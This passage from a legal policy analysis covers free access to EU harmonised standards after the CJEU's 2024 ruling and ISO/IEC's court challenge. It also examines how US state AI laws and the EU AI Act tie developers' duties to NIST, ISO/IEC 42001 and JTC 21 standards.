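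The CJEU also did not decide whether the EU must publish harmonised standards without a request. The case was about a refused request, so the only remedy was disclosure to the people who had made it. A broad reading of the judgment would make the present system hard to defend, because if people need free access to the law to know their duties, it is odd to make each of them apply for it separately.

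Regulation 1049/2001 leaves in place any copyright in a released document, which may still prevent recipients from reposting a standard. In 2017 an appeal court in Hamburg ruled against Public.Resource.Org on copyright grounds for posting German versions of European standards. The CJEU's 2024 ruling does not contradict that decision. Europe has no general fair use defence like the one that protected the organisation in Washington.

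### How to get a copy now

A reader can request a harmonised standard from the Commission after finding its exact number and edition in the Official Journal. Any EU citizen or resident may apply without giving a reason, and the institutions may also accept requests from other people. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can take another 15 in exceptional cases. An applicant who gets a refusal or no answer can ask the Commission to reconsider and, if that fails, can complain to the European Ombudsman or sue in the General Court.

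The Commission supplies standards through an online portal that requires an EU Login account. It watermarks texts that belong to ISO or to the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), ISO's counterpart for electrical standards. CEN and CENELEC run a site where people can read harmonised standards but not keep copies. That site is quicker for checking a single clause, but a researcher comparing editions or a small manufacturer that needs a working copy is better off requesting one from the Commission.

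Public.Resource.Org objects to these limits. Its objection to the read-only site has a good legal basis, because Regulation 1049/2001 lets applicants choose between inspecting a document and receiving a copy. The Commission could not satisfy that right just by pointing applicants to a website that prevents copying. The login and the watermarks are harder to challenge. They are a nuisance and may deter people who don't want their name attached to a request, but applicants still get the text.

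A more basic weakness is that Regulation 1049/2001 covers only documents that an EU institution holds. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade, reports that some standards have not reached the Commission at all because of copyright restrictions. The Commission cannot disclose a standard it has not received, and it cannot properly assess one either. A publisher that withholds a standard in protest therefore puts its own customers at risk of losing the presumption of conformity.

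### The challenge by ISO and IEC

Many European standards are international standards with a European cover and a few added pages. For example, the European version of ISO 13485, the standard that FDA adopted for medical devices, is a harmonised standard under the EU's device rules. When the EU discloses such standards, it therefore affects the income of ISO and IEC, the two Geneva organisations that sell the same text worldwide.

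On 27 September 2024 the Commission decided to release international standards belonging to ISO and IEC in response to access requests. The two organisations sued in the General Court on 6 December. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025) sets out three grounds:

- **No consultation.** The Commission should have consulted ISO and IEC before it released their documents, as Article 4(4) of Regulation 1049/2001 requires unless the answer is already clear.
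- **No separate look at the public interest.** The Commission failed to ask whether an overriding public interest exists for international standards, as opposed to harmonised ones.
- **No look at international relations.** The Commission did not consider whether disclosure would harm the EU's relations with the rest of the world.

The public interest argument looks the weakest. Once CEN adopts an ISO text and the Commission cites it, that text has the legal effects that mattered in the 2024 ruling, and a reader who receives only the European pages cannot tell what the standard requires. The consultation argument may well succeed, but the Commission could then consult and reach the same decision again.

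The international relations exception could be important because Article 4(1) requires an institution to refuse access if it finds a real risk to international relations, and no public interest can override that refusal. ISO and IEC would still have to persuade the court that a dispute with two nongovernmental organisations, or its effects on trade, is a matter of international relations in this sense. If they did, the 2024 ruling would be much less useful in every field where Europe adopts international standards. The court does not appear to have given judgment in the case by early December 2026.

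### The proposed replacement and the question of money

The Commission proposed a new standardisation regulation on 6 October 2026, most of which concerns speed. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the Commission expects to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four by setting firmer deadlines and letting other organisations contribute to technical work. The Commission also wants to write the CJEU's rulings on access into the regulation and guarantee free access to standards developed under EU law through "dedicated repositories". The Commission's announcement, reprinted in Spain as *La Comisión adopta una propuesta para acelerar el desarrollo de normas* (2026), describes the repositories in the same terms.

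With a standing repository, readers would not have to apply for standards and wait for them. It would also take the law further than the CJEU ordered in 2024, but no further than the Commission's reading of the case. In its highlights of a March 2026 hearing, the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, summarises the view of Guillaume Roty, who heads the Commission's standards policy unit, that the CJEU requires standards to be "public, free, and accessible" (EESC, 2026).

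The public summaries leave out the terms that will decide how useful the repositories are. EUbusiness mentions neither copyright nor compensation for standards bodies. "Free access" could mean a file that people can download and search, or a read-only page like the one CEN and CENELEC already run, and it may or may not cover ISO and IEC texts. Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal, so anyone who wants to influence the law can still press them on these points.

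Compensation matters because the national bodies that sell European standards also run much of the system that produces them. Fortuna (2024) reported for Euronews that the CJEU's ruling could slow a lucrative business. The title of Kanevskaia's case note on the ruling, *Is it really all about the money?*, refers to the same issue. Manufacturers buy standards but also send engineers to write them, so they could lose more from a weaker system than they would save on buying standards.

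ETSI is the best evidence that free standards are possible. It provides its whole catalogue for free and is funded mainly by membership fees. But its members include large telecoms companies with a strong commercial interest in shaping the standards their equipment will use. A national body that covers toys, lifts and concrete has many smaller participants. If it raised committee members' fees to replace lost sales, consumer groups and small firms would be the first to leave, which would defeat the proposal's other aim of including more of them. Public funding would avoid that problem, and there is a fair case for it because the EU requests these standards and relies on them in its laws. The funding need not replace all sales income, because harmonised standards are a minority of what CEN and CENELEC publish and companies would still pay for the rest.

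CEN and CENELEC support faster standards but warn that several parts of the Commission's proposal could weaken and fragment the system, according to Zazoom's *CEN e CENELEC intervengono sulla proposta della Commissione UE per la revisione* (2026). This early criticism is about how the system is organised, and the summary of their statement does not mention free access. They had earlier discussed the accessibility of standards in part of a presentation to national officials, which is included in the Council of the EU's *CEN-CENELEC role in the ESS after the Revision of 1025/2012* (2025).

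Advocates of open technology are more positive. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open source software and open standards. Adach counts access to harmonised standards among the problems that made a revision necessary. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, a Greek organisation with similar aims, adds in *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026) that standards bodies would have to publish a list of everyone who took part in developing each standard. This would help readers of a standard see whose interests shaped it.

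## Tying an AI rule to a NIST, ISO/IEC or European standard

Someone drafting an AI rule can choose among three main sources: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and the European standards that the committee JTC 21 is writing for the EU's AI Act. The main AI standards mostly describe how a company should organise its work, so it is harder to tell whether a company has met them than it is with, for example, a steel pipe standard that gives a measurable wall thickness.

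### What each document requires of a developer

NIST published its framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance. It is free, and anyone in the United States may copy it because US copyright does not cover the work of federal employees. The framework has four functions. A company sets policies and assigns responsibility ("govern"), works out where a system will be used and whom it could harm ("map"), tests for those harms ("measure") and decides what to do about them ("manage"). NIST lists 72 outcomes under these functions, but few set a threshold for meeting them. For example, one outcome is that the organisation has determined and documented its risk tolerance, which a company could achieve however much risk it tolerates.

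ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard like ISO 13485, which FDA's device rule incorporates by reference. It requires a company to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls from an annex or justify leaving them out, audit itself and have senior management review the results. Outside auditors can certify compliance. The certificate covers the company's processes, so it does not show that a particular model is safe. ISO and IEC hold the copyright, and a copy costs roughly 200 Swiss francs.

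JTC 21 is a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. The first standard it finished for the AI Act is EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of companies providing high-risk AI, such as hiring or law-enforcement software. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life cycle. National standards bodies sell it, and Germany's DIN (2026) charged from €149.80 even for the draft.

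ISO/IEC 42001 cannot replace the European standard. The European Commission assessed it against Article 17 of the AI Act and found it unsuitable, because the two differ in their overall objectives and their definitions of risk. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company could therefore manage risks to its own objectives well and still neglect harm to the people its system rejects for jobs.

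### How three US states refer to these documents

Colorado's 2024 AI Act gave outside documents the largest role. It required companies that use high-risk AI to run a risk-management programme, and used the latest NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for whether that programme was reasonable. It also offered an affirmative defence to a company that found and fixed a violation while following a recognised framework. The reference to NIST was dynamic, but the one to ISO/IEC 42001 had no year, so it was unclear whether a later edition would count.

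The legislature postponed the Act to June 2026, then appears to have replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and focuses on notices and explanations for people affected by automated decisions. It seems to drop the risk-management programme and the references to standards. Many compliance guides still describe the 2024 version.

Texas's HB 149, in effect since January 2026, bans certain intentional uses of AI, such as unlawful discrimination, but protects a company that discovers its own violation in specified ways. One such way is an internal review, provided that the company substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 supplement to the main framework, or with another recognised framework. This clause does not protect a company that follows every suggestion in the Profile but first learns of a violation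 from the state's attorney general.

California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, covers the largest developers of the most advanced models. They must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practices. SB 53 does not name a particular standard, and a developer could probably meet this requirement by explaining that it uses very little of any standard. But the law also requires developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a company that promises in its framework to follow ISO/IEC 42001 may make that voluntary standard binding on itself.

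| State law | Document | Legal role | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 Act (apparently replaced) | NIST framework; ISO/IEC 42001 | Benchmark for a duty, and part of a defence | Latest for NIST; undated for ISO/IEC |
| Texas, HB 149 | NIST Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework | Part of a defence | Most recent |
| California, SB 53 | None named | Disclosure | Whichever the developer chooses |

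### The objection to "latest version" clauses

A federal agency could not write the Texas clause into a binding rule, because 1 CFR Part 51 allows only static references. State legislatures have more freedom, but state constitutions generally reserve lawmaking to the legislature, and a legislature that adopts future NIST editions approves text that does not yet exist. Courts in several states have struck down such clauses or read them as adopting only the edition that existed when the law passed. Texas courts are especially wary of delegating power to private bodies, under a 1997 state Supreme Court decision about a foundation that taxed cotton growers to fight boll weevils. The Texas clause is easier to defend because NIST is a public agency, but Texans do not elect the people who direct it.

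In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. If a state's law gives a defence to companies that follow the framework, a revision like that would change the terms of the defence without a vote in the state.

Defenders of these clauses reply that offering a defence to companies that follow a standard does not require anyone to follow it. This is a good answer for Texas, where the statute itself defines the forbidden conduct and a company can ignore NIST's framework without breaking the law. The answer would be much weaker under a law that only required developers to take "reasonable care", because following the framework might then be the only safe way to know what the duty was. Toymakers in Europe are in a similar position with harmonised standards.

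The reply also doesn't help a company that built its programme around one edition and loses the defence when the next edition is published. A drafter can fix this by letting companies rely on the edition that was current when they acted, or on the old edition for a year after a revision.

### The European route

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, high-risk systems that meet a cited harmonised standard get the usual presumption of conformity, but only for the requirements that the standard covers. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in 2023 and replaced that request in 2025 to match the final Act. The two bodies must report every six months, including on how well they have involved small firms and civil society.

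As a fallback, Article 41 lets the Commission adopt common specifications, which are its own technical requirements. It may do so if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, and no suitable standard is cited or expected soon. Following these specifications also creates a presumption of conformity. They are not wholly optional, because a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. Readers can get them in full, for free, in the Official Journal.

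Delays in the standards contributed to a change in the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites them as one reason complying with the Act had become more burdensome than expected. The regulation postponed the high-risk obligations and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Those obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in some products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as toys.

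The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning common specifications. It preferred to fill gaps with guidance and said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. That is understandable while JTC 21 is still working on the standards, but guidance creates no presumption of conformity.

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. The Commission cited it through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. As of early December, it appears to be the only JTC 21 standard cited for the AI Act. The risk-management standard, prEN 18228, is still a draft, and CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is the version that went out for comment in May. Standards on cybersecurity,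 logging and other subjects are also still to come.

### How far the right of access reaches

The CJEU's 2024 ruling on the toy standards should now cover EN 18286, because a provider that follows the standard gains a legal advantage. Anyone in the EU can ask the Commission for a copy. Between July and October, the standard was finished and on sale but not yet cited in the Official Journal, and the Commission's view was that the ruling did not yet apply. That view fits the CJEU's reasoning, which rests on a standard's legal effects. But the delay is inconvenient for companies, which need to start building a quality system well before the law requires one.

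Draft standards are harder to get from the Commission but sometimes easier to get elsewhere. Each draft goes through a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body. DIN sold CEN-CENELEC's draft of EN 18286, *prEN 18286* (2025), while the Greek standards body posted it on its website. A developer who wants to read prEN 18228 could check several national sites before paying for it.

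The Commission also says that it must refuse requests for minutes, agendas and experts' contributions because releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Commission is right that the 2024 ruling does not require their release, but that ruling was about finished standards. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026, points out that the CJEU took no position on drafting papers. The Commission would still have to weigh the public interest in each case. Releasing an agenda also seems unlikely to reduce CEN's sales.

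The right of access is least certain for ISO/IEC documents. The Commission has not cited ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act, so the ruling gives nobody a right to read it. If a cited European standard required compliance with a clause of an ISO/IEC document, a reader could reasonably argue for access to that clause. The Third Circuit accepted similar reasoning in the UpCodes case, but no EU court has done so, and ISO and IEC are already challenging the release of their texts in Case T-631/24. JTC 21 can avoid much of the problem by printing what readers need in its own standards. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 did this for vocabulary, with about six pages of management-system terms alone.

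### The Ombudsman's inquiry into JTC 21

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the committee's minutes and working papers, and to ensure a better balance of interests.

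Fortuna reported that 78 of 143 JTC 21 members, or 55 percent, represented companies or consultancies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM, and that 9 percent represented civil society. The Commission responded by citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. The two figures may be compatible, because they come from different methods and perhaps different groups of people. Outsiders cannot check this, because the questionnaire results are on a closed platform and the membership list there leaves out experts' employers.

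The Commission defended its own supervision. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, and in February 2025 about a dozen staff reviewed every draft and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, because this would exclude the companies that build AI. That is a fair objection to banning conflicts, but it doesn't justify keeping them secret, since publishing affiliations would exclude nobody.

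CEN and CENELEC replied that their internal rules restrict working documents to the bodies involved, but that anyone can comment on the finished draft during the public enquiry. They also said they had done more than usual for AI, with a dedicated website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness that had about 500 subscribers.

Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and added a series of suggestions. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of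 EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the outcome two days later and led with that request. The Commission can ignore the suggestions because the Ombudsman cannot enforce them. The Commission's own October 2026 proposal would go further on one point, the public list of participants.

### One duty drafted four ways

Suppose a legislature wants AI developers to run a risk-management system. It could write:

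- **(a) A mandatory standard:** "A developer shall operate a management system that complies with ISO/IEC 42001:2023."
- **(b) A defence:** "A developer is not liable for failing to manage a risk if it proves that it followed the latest version of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework."
- **(c) A presumption:** "A developer that meets a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is presumed to satisfy the risk-management duty, so far as the standard covers it."
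- **(d) Its own text:** "Before release, a developer shall identify foreseeable harms, test for them, record the results and reduce any serious risk it finds."

| | (a) ISO/IEC duty | (b) NIST defence | (c) European presumption | (d) Regulator's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Every developer covered | Nobody by the framework; the underlying duty still binds | Nobody by the standard; the underlying duty still binds | Every developer covered |
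| Which edition counts | 2023 only | The latest | The cited edition | The text in force |
| Who can read it free | Everyone, if the publisher offers a free copy | Everyone | Anyone in the EU, on request | Everyone |
| Who may copy it | Licensees; others must rely on fair use in the US | Anyone in the US | Licensees; a copy from the Commission carries no right to repost | Anyone |
| What happens on revision | The old edition binds until the law changes | The defence changes at once | The old edition counts until the Commission changes the citation | The regulator must amend its own rule |

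Option (a) involves more than one standard, because ISO/IEC 42001 takes its vocabulary from ISO/IEC 22989. The drafter would have to deal with that document too, as FDA did with ISO 9000. A small developer would need both, and would probably also want ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on AI risk management. If each costs about as much as ISO 13485, the three should come to about 600 Swiss francs. ISO and IEC give away some of their joint computing standards, so the developer should check for free copies first. The documents would cost far less than a certification audit or the staff time that compliance takes, but their price is a real barrier for an open-source volunteer who only wants to find out whether the law applies.

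Option (c) cannot yet be used for this duty because prEN 18228 is still a draft. EN 18286 covers the wider quality system and does not replace prEN 18228.

For a US state, the best choice is probably (d) for the duty, combined with a modified version of (b). The legislature would list the few things every developer must do, in words anyone can read and copy, and offer the NIST framework as one way to show good practice. The statute should name the 2023 edition, let a state agency adopt later ones after public comment, and require the developer to produce records of what it tested and changed. Without those records, a company could claim the defence with little more than a policy document that uses NIST's headings.
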